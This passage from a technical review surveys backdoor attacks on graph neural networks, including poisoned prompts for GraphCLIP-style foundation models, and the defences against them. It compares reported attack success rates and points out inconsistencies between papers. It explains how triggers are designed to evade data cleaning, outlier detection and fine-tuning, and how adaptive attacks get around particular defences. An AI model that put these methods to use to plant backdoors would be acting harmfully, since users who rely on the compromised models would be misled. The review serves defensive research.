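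Ten poisoned nodes are also a larger share of the training signal than they seem, because under the usual protocol only about 10% of nodes have labels. On Cora, that is roughly 270 nodes, or 39 per class, so ten false labels enlarge the target class by about a quarter. On OGB-arxiv, 160 poisoned nodes equal about 1% of the labelled nodes.

### Why a few poisoned nodes are enough

A model with one adjustable weight shows why the ASR falls so slowly. Let $w$ be the weight that the model gives the trigger as evidence for the target class. Each poisoned node's other features count 2 against that class, so its score is $w - 2$, and the model outputs the target class if the score is positive. With $k$ poisoned nodes and a standard penalty on large weights, training minimises

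$$k \ln\left(1 + e^{-(w-2)}\right) + \frac{w^2}{20}$$

The clean nodes carry no trigger, so their loss doesn't depend on $w$ and doesn't appear in this expression. The penalty is therefore the only term that limits the size of $w$.

| Poisoned nodes $k$ | Weight $w$ | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.96 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 2.90 | 71.1% |

Deleting 99 of 100 poisoned nodes reduces the weight $w$ by a factor of only 2.4, and the trigger still changes the prediction for a similar host. The loss on each remaining poisoned node grows as $w$ shrinks, so each one has a larger effect on $w$.

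A real model has more freedom than this. It can fit a single false label by memorising that node's own features, in which case the trigger has no effect on other hosts. With several dissimilar hosts, the trigger becomes the simplest explanation for all their labels. This is a good reason for UGBA to pick nodes from different clusters. It may also explain why SBA needs so many examples, since its triggers have ordinary features and are harder to tell apart from real neighbours.

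Liu and colleagues found near-identical triggers for GTA and DPGBA on Cora. This similarity also makes partial removal less useful, because each remaining copy is an example of almost exactly the pattern the attacker will use at test time.

### Prune and OD, and how attackers got around them

Dai and colleagues proposed a cleaning method called Prune, which cuts the edges whose two nodes have the lowest cosine similarity. In their first test on OGB-arxiv, they cut the lowest 10%. A stricter version also discards the labels of the nodes that the cut edges connected, since some of those labels may be false.

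With 2,400 poisoned nodes, Prune lowered GTA's attack success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, and discarding labels as well lowered it to 0.04%. Prune worked less well against SBA-Gen, whose features come from a distribution fitted to real nodes, lowering its success rate from 70.8% to 31.2%, or to 15.3% with label discarding. On a graph without an attack, Prune lowered accuracy by about three points.

UGBA defeats Prune through its similarity penalty:

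$$\sum_{(u,v)} \max\left(0,\; T - \mathrm{sim}(u,v)\right)$$

The penalty reaches zero once every edge the attacker adds connects nodes with a similarity of at least $T$. To remove these edges, the defender would have to raise the cut-off above $T$, which would also remove many real edges. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, Prune reduced GTA's attack success rate from 75.0% to 0.01%, but UGBA's only from 96.6% to 93.1%.

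Zhang, Dai and colleagues responded with outlier detection (OD). They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the graph's features and connections and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual patterns less accurately than common ones, so they delete the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. On Cora, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of both GTA and UGBA from over 91% to zero.

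DPGBA's in-distribution triggers mostly get past outlier detection. Their reconstruction errors are close to the average for real nodes. Outlier detection reduced the attack success rate on Cora only from 96.7% to 93.9%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues later tested both cleaning methods against DPGBA, with 40 poisoned nodes on Cora and 565 on OGB-arxiv. On Cora, the attack success rate was 97.72% without a defence, 91.82% with Prune and 94.33% with OD. On OGB-arxiv, the rates were 95.63%, 90.47% and 93.30%.

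Prune's poor performance here is a little surprising, because DPGBA doesn't require triggers to resemble their hosts. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Prune lowered DPGBA's ASR from 96.3% to 20.0% on Cora and from 92.6% to 10.7% on OGB-arxiv. The two groups may have used different cut-offs.

With Prune on Cora, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report ASRs of 17.63% for GTA and 98.89% for UGBA. Dai and colleagues had already published exactly the same figures, although one paper specifies 40 poisoned nodes and the other 10. The two sets of results are probably not independent, so there is less evidence on Prune for these attacks than the number of papers suggests.

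An attacker can also try to satisfy both constraints. Liu and colleagues combined UGBA with DPGBA and reported an ASR on Cora of 96.3% without a defence and 95.7% with either Prune or OD. These figures are doubtful because the paper also reports that Prune disconnected about 39% of the test triggers, which is hard to reconcile with such a high ASR.

### How many triggers each method finds

Liu and colleagues measured recall (the share of triggers that a method finds) and precision (the share of flagged nodes that are triggers) for the trigger nodes attached directly to a host. The table gives recall and then precision, in per cent, on Cora's training graph.

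| | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | 100 / 0.9 | 100 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 90 / 0.7 |
| OD | 0 / 0 | 100 / 8.2 | 100 / 15.2 | 0 / 0 |
| SimGuard | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

(The paper mixes fractions and percentages for Prune against DPGBA. A precision of 0.7% is the reading that best fits the other results.)

With ten triggers in the graph, a precision of 0.86% means that Prune flagged about 1,160 nodes, over half of Cora's training graph. Cutting so much may be why Prune did much better against DPGBA here than in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. OD flagged only about 66 nodes in the UGBA test, or 3% of the graph.

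SimGuard detects triggers by their similarity to one another. It groups nodes with nearly identical features and flags a group if its members also have almost the same number of edges. A separate score catches triggers like UGBA's, which vary more. Detection was perfect in these tests, but it depends on attackers continuing to produce near-identical triggers.

Finding every training trigger doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR). In Liu and colleagues' tests on Cora, outlier detection (OD) found all of the GTA attack's triggers, but the ASR was still 100%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, however, report an ASR of 0.04%.

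This is probably because only one group also used OD at test time. In Zhang, Dai and colleagues' protocol, the defender keeps the trained autoencoder and its threshold, and deletes flagged nodes from the test graph as well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues probably followed that protocol, since the two papers share a first author. If so, most triggers never reached the model, and the 0.04% is weak evidence about data cleaning.

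Test-time filtering probably also explains much of Prune's success against DPGBA. Liu and colleagues report that on OGB-arxiv, Prune detected none of the triggers in the training graph but all of those in the test graph, and the attack success rate was 10.7%. If both detection figures are right, the model still had its backdoor, and the filter stopped the attacker from activating it.

Prune was a weak filter against UGBA on CiteSeer. It found 20% of the training triggers and 30% of the test triggers, and the attack success rate was 76%, so most of the triggers that got through still worked. To measure the effect of cleaning the training data alone, a researcher would have to turn the filter off at test time.

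### Clean-label attacks

Attackers can't always add false labels. A social network's staff may label its fake accounts, for example, and store the labels in a protected system. Clean-label attackers therefore poison only nodes that already have the target label. Against the payment company, the attacker would open new accounts and link them to honest customers whom the company has correctly labelled "legitimate". A search for false labels finds nothing, and discarding the labels of suspicious nodes only removes correct ones.

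The drawback for the attacker is that training puts less weight on the trigger when the poisoned nodes' other features already favor the target class. In the one-weight example, suppose those features count 2 for the target class instead of against it. With ten poisoned nodes, training then stops at a weight of 1.93 instead of 4.95, which is slightly too low to flip a host whose features count 2 against the target class.

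*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* adapts older attacks to this setting and compares them with ERBA, a clean-label attack that uses random subgraphs. With 100 poisoned nodes on PubMed, the ASR was 22.2% for ERBA, 38.4% for GTA, 64.2% for DPGBA and 71.1% for UGBA. PubMed has only three classes, so ordinary mistakes may account for much of the two lowest figures. Poisoning 300 nodes instead of 100 changed none of the results by more than a point. (The one-weight example would predict some improvement, so it leaves something out.)

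According to the paper, real neighbours outweigh the triggers. For poisoned nodes on Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12% of the three most important nodes with ERBA, 21% with GTA, 34% with DPGBA and 42% with UGBA.

BA-Logic, the paper's own attack, addresses this in two ways. It first trains a GCN on the clean graph and looks for target-class nodes that the GCN finds hard to classify. Each candidate gets the score

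$$U(v) = 1 - p(y_t \mid v) - \sum_{c} p(c \mid v) \ln p(c \mid v)$$

where $p(c \mid v)$ is the probability that the GCN gives to class $c$. The score is high if the GCN doubts the correct label and spreads its probability over several classes. The features of such a node don't explain its label well, which gives the model a reason to use the trigger.

BA-Logic then trains its trigger generator to make the trigger matter more than the real neighbours. It measures the importance of node $j$ by how strongly the target-class score $\hat{y}_t$ responds to small changes in that node's features:

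$$S_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{y}_t}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2$$

The generator incurs a penalty unless the trigger nodes' total importance exceeds that of the real nodes by a margin $T$:

$$\max\left(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{j \in \text{trigger}} S_j - \sum_{j \in \text{real}} S_j\Big)\right)$$

Another term keeps the trigger similar to its host, as in UGBA. Training alternates between the generator and a surrogate model that learns from the poisoned graph with its correct labels.

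Against a graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora, BA-Logic had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.52%, compared with 68.32% for the clean-label version of UGBA and 59.55% for that of DPGBA. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 83.59%, close to the unattacked model's 83.78%. Across three types of GNN on Cora, PubMed and Flickr, BA-Logic's ASR was never below 94.8%. On OGB-arxiv, its ASR was still 96.75% with the Prune defense applied.

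Triggers can still be visible in the data when the labels are correct. BA-Logic adds nodes to the graph, and its similarity term doesn't force their features to be in-distribution, so an outlier detector or a search for near-copies might find them.

Deleting the training triggers might not be enough, however. A trigger designed to strongly influence a surrogate model may also influence a clean model, so some of the 98.52% attack success rate could come from ordinary evasion. Attaching BA-Logic's triggers to test nodes of a GCN trained on the original graph would show how much of it does.

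### Backdoors in pretrained encoders and shared prompts

A poisoned encoder can pass a backdoor to a classifier that has only ever seen clean data. Let $h$ be the encoder, and suppose the attacker has trained it to give a triggered node nearly the same vector as an ordinary node $u$ from the target class:

$$h(a(v, g)) \approx h(u)$$

The defender keeps the encoder fixed and trains a classifier on its output vectors. If the classifier labels $u$ correctly with some margin, it must give the triggered node the same label, because the two nodes' vectors are almost identical. The defender can't prevent this by cleaning the data or by training a better classifier on the same vectors. CrossBA, an earlier attack, pairs a poisoned pretrained encoder with an optimised trigger.

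Attackers may not have access to the encoder if a trustworthy organisation trains and publishes it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, therefore attack the graph prompt. A graph prompt is a small trainable addition, such as a vector or a few extra nodes, that adapts a fixed encoder to a new task. A small classifier called the task header turns the encoder's output into labels. Users can download both the prompt and the task header from third parties.

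In the TGPA attack, the attacker prepares the prompt and the header on a private poisoned graph and publishes only the finished components. The user never receives a poisoned training example, so they have no poisoned data to clean. The attacker can also poison as many nodes as they like, since nobody else will inspect that graph.

Poisoning the header alone works badly because it has so few parameters. When Lin and colleagues adapted SBA, GTA and UGBA in this way for one common prompting method, GraphPrompt, the ASR on Cora and PubMed stayed below 32%. TGPA first trains an ordinary prompt and header on clean data. It then alternates between two steps:

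- It adjusts the prompt and header so that clean nodes keep their correct labels and triggered nodes get the target class.
- It adjusts a trigger generator so that its triggers push more nodes into the target class.

With GraphPrompt on Cora, TGPA had an attack success rate of 91.3%, and clean accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 73.2%. Across three prompting methods and three datasets, the attack success rate ranged from 70.8% to 100%.

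*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to graph foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant to work on many different graphs. Its main target, GraphCLIP, uses a language model to turn each node's text into features, then picks the class whose written description is closest to the node's vector. The older attacks are much weaker when the attacker can submit only text and so can't set features directly.

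The DTGBA attack uses two triggers together. A large language model slightly rewrites the target node's text to favour the target class. A generator then attaches up to three nodes whose texts come from the real graph, so the added texts look natural. The attacker trains the prompt to respond to this combination.

With five labelled examples per class on Cora, DTGBA had an attack success rate of 94.35%, which fell to 84.43% when it added only one node. Clean accuracy was 68.87%, compared with 70.66% for a clean prompt. The adapted version of GTA had an attack success rate of 71.00% but lowered accuracy to 56.78%, which a user would probably notice.

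It isn't clear how much of this success depends on the planted backdoor. Xue and colleagues found that the attack success rate was higher when more of the rewritten texts counted as the target class on their own. Rewriting a paper's text to sound like another subject could fool a clean prompt too. Separating the two effects would require testing the same triggers with a clean prompt.

### Whether fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor

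Fine-tuning means continuing to train all or part of a trained model, usually on a small dataset. Clean data contains no triggers, so the training loss does not directly penalize the model's response to them. In the one-weight example, $k$ is now zero and only the penalty on large weights reduces $w$. A real network uses the same parameters for triggered and ordinary nodes, so fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor as a side effect.

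Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the task header on clean data while keeping the attacker's prompt. They also prepared TGPA for it in advance. During the attack, they look for the small change $\delta$ to the prompt $p$ that would do the most harm to the backdoor, then train the prompt to work despite that change:

$$\min_{p}\; \left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(p) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(p + \delta)\right]$$

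The first term is the loss on clean nodes and the second is the loss on triggered ones. $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The attacker trains the header at the same time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with GraphPrompt, in per cent.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGPA before fine-tuning | 91.3 | 94.2 | 88.3 |
| TGPA after fine-tuning | 76.3 | 78.1 | 74.6 |
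| TGPA without the protection, after fine-tuning | 41.0 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the protected attack by 14 to 16 percentage points. The paper's text gives the drop as less than 5%, which contradicts its tables. Without the protection, fine-tuning left an ASR of roughly 40%, so it helps against an attacker who hasn't planned for it. That rate is still too high for a user to rely on fine-tuning alone.

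Xue and colleagues use a simpler method to prepare their attack for fine-tuning. A second version of the attack, DTGBA++, adds random noise to the prompt during training and randomly removes nodes and edges from the graphs. They describe the basic attack's performance after fine-tuning as acceptable and DTGBA++'s as particularly high.

If the encoder is trustworthy, the user can do better than fine-tuning by discarding the downloaded prompt and header and training new ones. Both are small, so this needs little data or computing power. Replacing only the header is not enough, because the prompt contains much of the backdoor. Lin and colleagues found that TGPA still worked when users trained their own header but kept the attacker's prompt.

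Even a new prompt and header may leave some risk. TGPA's attacker has a copy of the encoder and uses it to optimise the triggers, so some triggers may push a node's vector towards the target class whatever prompt the user trains. A poisoned encoder is harder to deal with, since the user has to repair or replace it.

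## Defences that act on the model or on test-time inputs

A defender who can't rely on deleting training triggers can instead train the model to resist the trigger, or remove the trigger from test inputs before the model processes them. In their designers' own tests, both approaches cut the attack success rate (ASR) to about the baseline rate or below. But other researchers have failed to reproduce some of these results, and most tests use the same kind of trigger in training and at test time.

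### RIGBD: training against the trigger

RIGBD, a defence by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, relies on the attacker's need for a model that behaves normally without the trigger. Cutting the edge between a poisoned node and its trigger should therefore change the model's prediction much more than cutting an edge to a real neighbour usually does.

Testing edges one at a time is slow in dense graphs. It also fails when two edges join the trigger to its host, because the second edge keeps the trigger active. RIGBD therefore drops edges at random:

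1. The defender trains an ordinary model on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
2. They delete each edge with probability $\beta$ and record the new predictions. They do this $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time.
3. They score each labelled node by how far its predictions moved.

The prediction-variance score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i,\, p_i^{k}\right)$$

where $p_i$ holds the class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph, $p_i^k$ holds those in round $k$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$. A trigger with one edge then loses it in about 10 of the 20 rounds, and a trigger with two edges loses both in about 5.

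RIGBD leaves out self-links when it computes these predictions. Without them, dropping half of a node's neighbours at random doesn't change the neighbours' average features in expectation. With a self-link, the node's own features would gain weight whenever neighbours were dropped, and clean nodes would get high scores too. If a round removes all of a node's edges, RIGBD puts them back. This seems to leave a gap, because a host whose only neighbour is the trigger would never lose it.

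To select suspects, the defender ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target class. They then go down the list until two nodes in a row have a different label. The nodes above that point are the suspects, $V_s$.

The final model minimises

$$\sum_{v \in V_s} \log f(v)_{y_t} + \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell\left(f(v), y_v\right)$$

where $f(v)_{y_t}$ is the probability of the target class and $V_L$ now means all labelled nodes, poisoned ones included. The second sum is ordinary training. The first rewards the model for giving suspects a low probability of the target class while their triggers are still attached.

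This is why RIGBD can do better than deletion. A trigger that imitates the neighbours of target-class nodes can fool a clean model, because the model's training data had no examples where such neighbours were misleading. The suspect nodes are such examples, and deletion removes them. To fit them without losing accuracy on real target-class nodes, RIGBD's model has to learn some difference between triggers and genuine neighbours.

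With RIGBD, DPGBA had an ASR of 0.01% on Cora, compared with 34.72% after complete removal. Across six datasets and three attacks (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA), the ASR with RIGBD never exceeded 0.34%, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary GCN. On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD detected 85% to 96% of the poisoned nodes, and at least 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested a variant that deletes the suspects and then trains normally. Against DPGBA triggers with two edges on OGB-arxiv, only the version with the robust loss brought the ASR close to zero. The gap was larger in the partial-removal experiment described earlier, where RIGBD found 17.4% of the triggers at the weakest detection setting. Deleting those triggers left an ASR of about 80%, while training with the robust loss left 1.86%.

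They attribute the 1.86% to RIGBD finding the most effective triggers first, but judging by the recall, chance seems to have played a larger part. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, a trigger with one edge had a 19% chance of losing it at least once, which is close to the share of triggers that RIGBD found.

The shape of the loss may be a better explanation. Each poisoned node that RIGBD missed pulls the model towards the target class with a strength proportional to $1 - f(v)_{y_t}$, so the pull fades once the model has fitted the false label. Suspects push the model away from the target class, and because their push is proportional to the same quantity, it grows as their target-class probability falls. With 98 suspects and 467 missed nodes, the suspects' combined push can outweigh the missed nodes' combined pull until the target-class probability on the missed nodes falls to about 79%. The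 model can keep those nodes above that level by memorising their own features, which doesn't help the attacker when a trigger is attached to a new node.

### Leaving the target class is not recovery

Liu and colleagues object that RIGBD's loss only pushes a node out of the target class, not towards the correct one. If an attacker disguises a database paper as a robotics paper, the defended model might label it as cryptography, which would still count as a successful defence when measured by ASR.

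They propose the Defense Recovery Rate (DRR), the share of triggered nodes that get back the label the model gave them before the attack:

$$\mathrm{DRR} = \frac{1}{|V_t|} \sum_{v \in V_t} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{after}}(v) = f_{\text{before}}(v)\right]$$

Here $V_t$ is the set of triggered nodes. This formula follows the paper's description. The formula printed in its appendix counts every node outside the target class both before the attack and after the defence, even if its label has changed. By that formula RIGBD would score far higher than the paper reports, so the printed version is probably a mistake. Even a DRR of 100% doesn't mean every label is correct, since some were wrong before the attack.

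For robust training, Liu and colleagues derive an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{DRR}] = \frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is now the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of triggered nodes that the model put in the target class before the attack. They make three assumptions: the trigger completely dominates the host's features, the original labels are spread evenly over the classes, and training pushes hosts equally towards every class except the target. A host from another class then returns to its old label only by luck, with probability $1/(K-1)$. A host that started in the target class can't return at all.

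Cora has seven classes, so if $\rho$ is 5.8%, the rate SimGuard left in most of the Cora tests, the expected DRR is 0.942/6, or 15.7%. If the target class had a seventh of the nodes, it would be 14.3%. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, the expected DRR can't exceed 2.6%.

Liu and colleagues gave RIGBD a perfect list of poisoned nodes so that they could assess its training separately from its detection. The table compares the resulting DRR (%) with SimGuard's.

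| | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, RIGBD with perfect detection | 53.1 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 24.7 |
| Cora, SimGuard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OGB-arxiv, RIGBD with perfect detection | 86.2 | 36.5 | 2.2 | 48.6 |
| OGB-arxiv, SimGuard | 97.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.1 |

The prediction is very accurate for GTA and UGBA on Cora and for UGBA on OGB-arxiv. It is much too low for DPGBA on OGB-arxiv and for SBA, whose weak triggers leave most of the host's evidence intact. The objection is right, but the formula describes a near-worst case.

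How much this matters depends on the task. With two classes, the expected value is $1-\rho$, and every fraudulent account that is no longer classified as "legitimate" gets the right label. But RIGBD's ASR of 0.01% is below the baseline rate, which suggests that its model has learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. An attacker could use that against honest customers, for example by attaching the trigger to a competitor's account, which might then be classified as fraudulent.

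### SimGuard: removing triggers at test time

If the defender deletes the trigger from the test graph, the model receives the host node's original neighbourhood and makes its original prediction. This is how SimGuard gets its high recovery rates. Its detector learns to recognise triggers from those in the training graph.

SimGuard first uses the clustering step described earlier, which flags groups of nearly identical nodes. It then trains an autoencoder on the remaining nodes and takes the 10% that it reconstructs best as a trusted clean sample, $y_1, \dots, y_m$. To catch triggers that vary more, it scores each node by its average distance from this sample:

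$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert x - y_i \rVert_1}{\lVert x \rVert_1 + \lVert y_i \rVert_1}$$

It sorts the scores and flags every node above the largest gap. Since there is always a largest gap, this rule would flag at least one node even in a graph without an attack.

The defender trains the detector, a small network, on the flagged nodes and the clean sample. Contrastive learning teaches it to give similar vectors to nodes in the same group, trigger or clean, and very different vectors to nodes in different groups. A final classifier then labels each vector as trigger or clean. The defender runs the trained detector on every new graph.

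Zhang, Lin and colleagues considered such a detector but decided against it for two reasons. A trigger may be a subgraph, so a detector would have to consider several nodes and their interactions together. The defender would also have to run it on each new graph, which adds computation.

SimGuard avoids the first problem by looking only for the trigger node attached to the host, since removing that node disconnects the rest of the trigger. It reduces the second by replacing the clustering, whose computation can grow with the square of the number of nodes, with one pass through a trained network. This pass still adds computation, but a payment company could limit it to accounts close to the one it is classifying.

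At test time the detector found every attached trigger node from all four attacks on all six datasets, and at least 99.6% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. On Cora, clean accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 75.2% to 84.1% for the undefended models.

These results depend on having enough similar triggers to learn from. The clustering needs groups of about ten nodes, so an attacker who poisons fewer might escape it, although the distance score could still catch the poisoned nodes. Triggers copied from many different real nodes would probably be harder to detect in both steps.

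### PRAETORIAN: two scores, filtering and unlearning

PRAETORIAN, the 2026 defence of Yang and colleagues, looks for two signs of a trigger. To compute the internal-correlation score, a masked autoencoder hides a node's features and predicts them from the surrounding nodes. The score is the inverse of the prediction error, so nodes that are unusually easy to predict score high and are treated as suspicious. Outlier detection (OD) instead flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct, using an autoencoder that receives the node's features as input. PRAETORIAN's autoencoder predicts those features without receiving them, which is easy if the rest of a memorable trigger is next to the node.

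The external-influence score measures what happens to a node's neighbours when the defender masks that node's features:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \left(\mathrm{KL}(y_j \,\Vert\, \bar{y}_j) + \mathrm{JS}(y_j \,\Vert\, \bar{y}_j)\right)$$

Here $y_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after masking, and JS is a symmetric, bounded relative of KL.

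Yang and colleagues justify the pair with a short theorem. A trigger's total effect on the host is the sum of what its nodes do separately and what they do only in combination. If the total has size $\Theta$, at least one of the two parts must have size $\Theta/2$ or more. The theorem holds for any trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that the practical scores will detect the larger part. In 40 runs, the two scores had correlations of 0.66 and 0.61 with the quantities they stand for.

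Each score misses attacks that the other catches. On OGB-arxiv, using only the internal correlation score left GTA with an ASR of 96%, because only one of its trigger nodes influences the host. Using only the external influence score left DPGBA with an ASR of 93%, because its trigger nodes are all connected and the others keep working when the defender masks one.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores, passes them along edges to the labelled nodes, and finds the largest gap among the top 10%. It keeps a label as a possible target class only if at least five high-scoring nodes have it. Then it removes the suspected hosts and triggers from the graph for ordinary training and adds an unlearning term. This term resembles RIGBD's robust loss but covers the trigger nodes as well as their hosts.

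PRAETORIAN cut the average ASR from 85.01% to 0.55% across four attacks and four datasets. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, 0.62 points below that of models trained on clean graphs. The paper's abstract puts the average ASR under rival defences at 20% or more, while its introduction puts it at 35% or more. The results table supports the higher figure, with averages from 35.05% for GNNGuard (a GNN that gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours) to 62.33% for Prune. On graphs without an attack, PRAETORIAN flagged about three nodes or fewer on average and lowered accuracy by at most 0.22 points.

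An ablation shows that the filtering does little by itself. The table gives the average ASR (%) over the four attacks, with the same suspects for all three repairs. The undefended averages come from the main experiments.

| | No defence | Removal only | Removal, unlearning on hosts | Removal, unlearning on hosts and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.0 | 62.4 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| PubMed | 77.5 | 70.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
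| OGB-arxiv | 83.1 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On OGB-arxiv, missed triggers could explain the 65.5%, since PRAETORIAN missed roughly 50 to 75 of the 565 poisoned nodes in three of the four attacks. They are a less likely explanation on Cora, where PRAETORIAN found every poisoned node for SBA, UGBA and DPGBA and 86% of them for GTA in the main experiments. If detection was as good in the ablation, the first three attacks must have averaged an ASR of about 50% or more against models trained without any poisoned nodes, even if GTA's ASR was 100%. This evidence is indirect, because Yang and colleagues ran the ablation separately and detection may have been worse, but it suggests that the 34.72% measured for DPGBA on Cora may not be the highest ASR possible against a clean model.

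*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also combines filtering with training against suspect nodes, but it finds them by comparing two models, one trained with the labels and one without. A poisoned node with a false label is close to the target class in the first model and far from it in the second. To detect clean-label attacks that alter a node's own features, DShield looks for nodes whose predictions depend on unusual features. On Cora, it reduced the ASR to 1.33%, compared with 54.47% for the next best defence. Its clean accuracy was 82.15%.

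### Disputes over reproduced results

Both later groups that tested RIGBD got much worse results than its designers did. The table shows the ASR (%) that remained after RIGBD was applied. The 2025 figures come from Liu and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Yang and colleagues. An asterisk marks a model whose clean accuracy was below 6%.

| Attack and dataset | Original paper | 2025 reproduction | 2026 reproduction |
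|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 0.00 | 99.55 | 57.69 |
| UGBA, Cora | 0.01 | 3.11 | 92.53 |
| DPGBA, Cora | 0.01 | 0.00* | 75.48 |
| GTA, PubMed | 0.01 | 3.02* | 77.85 |
| UGBA, PubMed | 0.01 | 97.03 | 95.48 |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 0.03 | 0.00* | 95.88 |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 0.00* | 94.64 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.00 | 4.02 | 61.48 |

The low rates with an asterisk are worthless, because those models misclassify nearly everything. Against DPGBA on Cora, RIGBD flagged about 550 nodes in the 2025 reproduction to find 10 triggers. Its robust loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing these mostly clean nodes away from the supposed target class. That could well ruin the model. (The 2025 paper gives identical results for DPGBA on Cora and PubMed, down to a clean accuracy of 1.85%, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.)

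Yang and colleagues attribute RIGBD's varying results to its sensitivity to attack strength. Under RIGBD, UGBA's ASR was 0.44% with 40 poisoned nodes and a similarity threshold of 0.5, but 92.44% with 10 nodes and a threshold of 0.1. The original paper used 40 nodes on Cora and 160 on PubMed, while Yang and colleagues used 10 on Cora and 40 on PubMed.

This can't explain the results on OGB-arxiv, where the number of poisoned nodes was 565 in both papers. The number of edges between the trigger and its host may matter there. In Yang and colleagues' version, the DPGBA trigger had three such edges, and random dropping removes all three in only one round out of eight.

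Results for other defences vary too. For GNNGuard against DPGBA on Cora, the three papers report ASRs of 85.61%, 5.21% and 18.09%. Each paper that reproduces RIGBD also proposes a competitor, so its authors had less reason to tune RIGBD well, although Yang and colleagues say they tuned every rival on validation data. An independent comparison with shared attack settings would be more convincing than any of these tables.

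The papers also disagree about when OD can be used. Liu and colleagues describe it as limited to training, while Yang and colleagues say that a defender can also use it at test time. Yang and colleagues are right that this is possible, since OD's inventors did use it on test graphs. To keep their comparison uniform, however, Yang and colleagues applied OD only in training, and GTA then had an ASR of 98.49% on Cora. This is close to Liu and colleagues' 100% and far from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' 0.04%. The result supports the earlier suspicion that the 0.04% came mostly from filtering test inputs.

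### What adaptive attacks have shown

An adaptive attack is designed to get past a particular defence. Prune and OD both looked strong until someone trained a trigger generator to pass their tests, so a defence's results against older attacks are weak evidence of how long it will remain effective.

Liu and colleagues attacked SimGuard by adding a penalty for similarity between triggers to the generator's loss. SimGuard still reduced the ASR to 5.7% or less in eight of nine tests. For the ninth, on Cora with a medium penalty, they report an ASR of 81.8% after the defence and a DRR of 94.8%. If 94.8% of the nodes had recovered their old labels, the ASR could hardly exceed about 11%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. If the ASR is correct, the attack succeeded. A heavier penalty weakened the attack on Cora, with an ASR of 59.4% even before the defence.

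Yang and colleagues tested more kinds of adaptive attack:

- **One-node clean-label triggers** leave no internal pattern to detect and have little visible influence on a host that already belongs to the target class. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, a DPGBA version had an ASR of 53.74% before the defence and 18.09% after it, the highest among the clean-label variants. PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes.
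- **Noisy triggers** carry random noise 30 times as large as the normal variation in the features. With many poisoned nodes and triggers of up to 100 nodes, the ASR on Cora could stay above 80% after the defence. A simple check on node degrees might catch such large additions.
- **A fully informed attacker** ran PRAETORIAN repeatedly and chose the triggers that worked best against it. The ASR still fell from 98.09% to zero. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped detection, but the third gave them away. The attack had already reduced clean accuracy to 71.56%, and the defence lowered it to 68.07%.
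- **Asymmetric triggers** are weak in the training data and strong at test time. The ASR fell from an average of 85% to zero.

The last of these comes closest to representing an attacker who plans for data cleaning. However, it uses SBA's random triggers, and its test triggers are stronger copies of the training triggers, so the model can still unlearn the pattern in advance.

An attacker may also be able to evade PRAETORIAN by staying below its minimum of five suspects per label. When Yang and colleagues raised the minimum to 11 on Cora, above the 10 nodes that the attacker had poisoned, the average ASR rose to 46%. Under the normal setting, an attacker who poisoned four nodes would evade the defence, though four may be too few to plant a backdoor.

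Yu and colleagues report that DShield withstood five adaptive attacks, including some by attackers who knew how it works and some that mixed false-label and clean-label poisoning. In all these papers, the defence's designers also designed the attacks on it, so outsiders with a reason to break it might find stronger ones.

### Guarantees from randomised subsampling

A certified defence comes with a proof that no trigger below a certain size can change a prediction. Zhang, Jia and colleagues adapted one such method, randomised subsampling, to graph classification. The defender makes many copies of each test graph. For each copy, the defender randomly samples node pairs, connected or not, and deletes the edges between all other pairs. The model classifies every copy, and the majority label is the final prediction.

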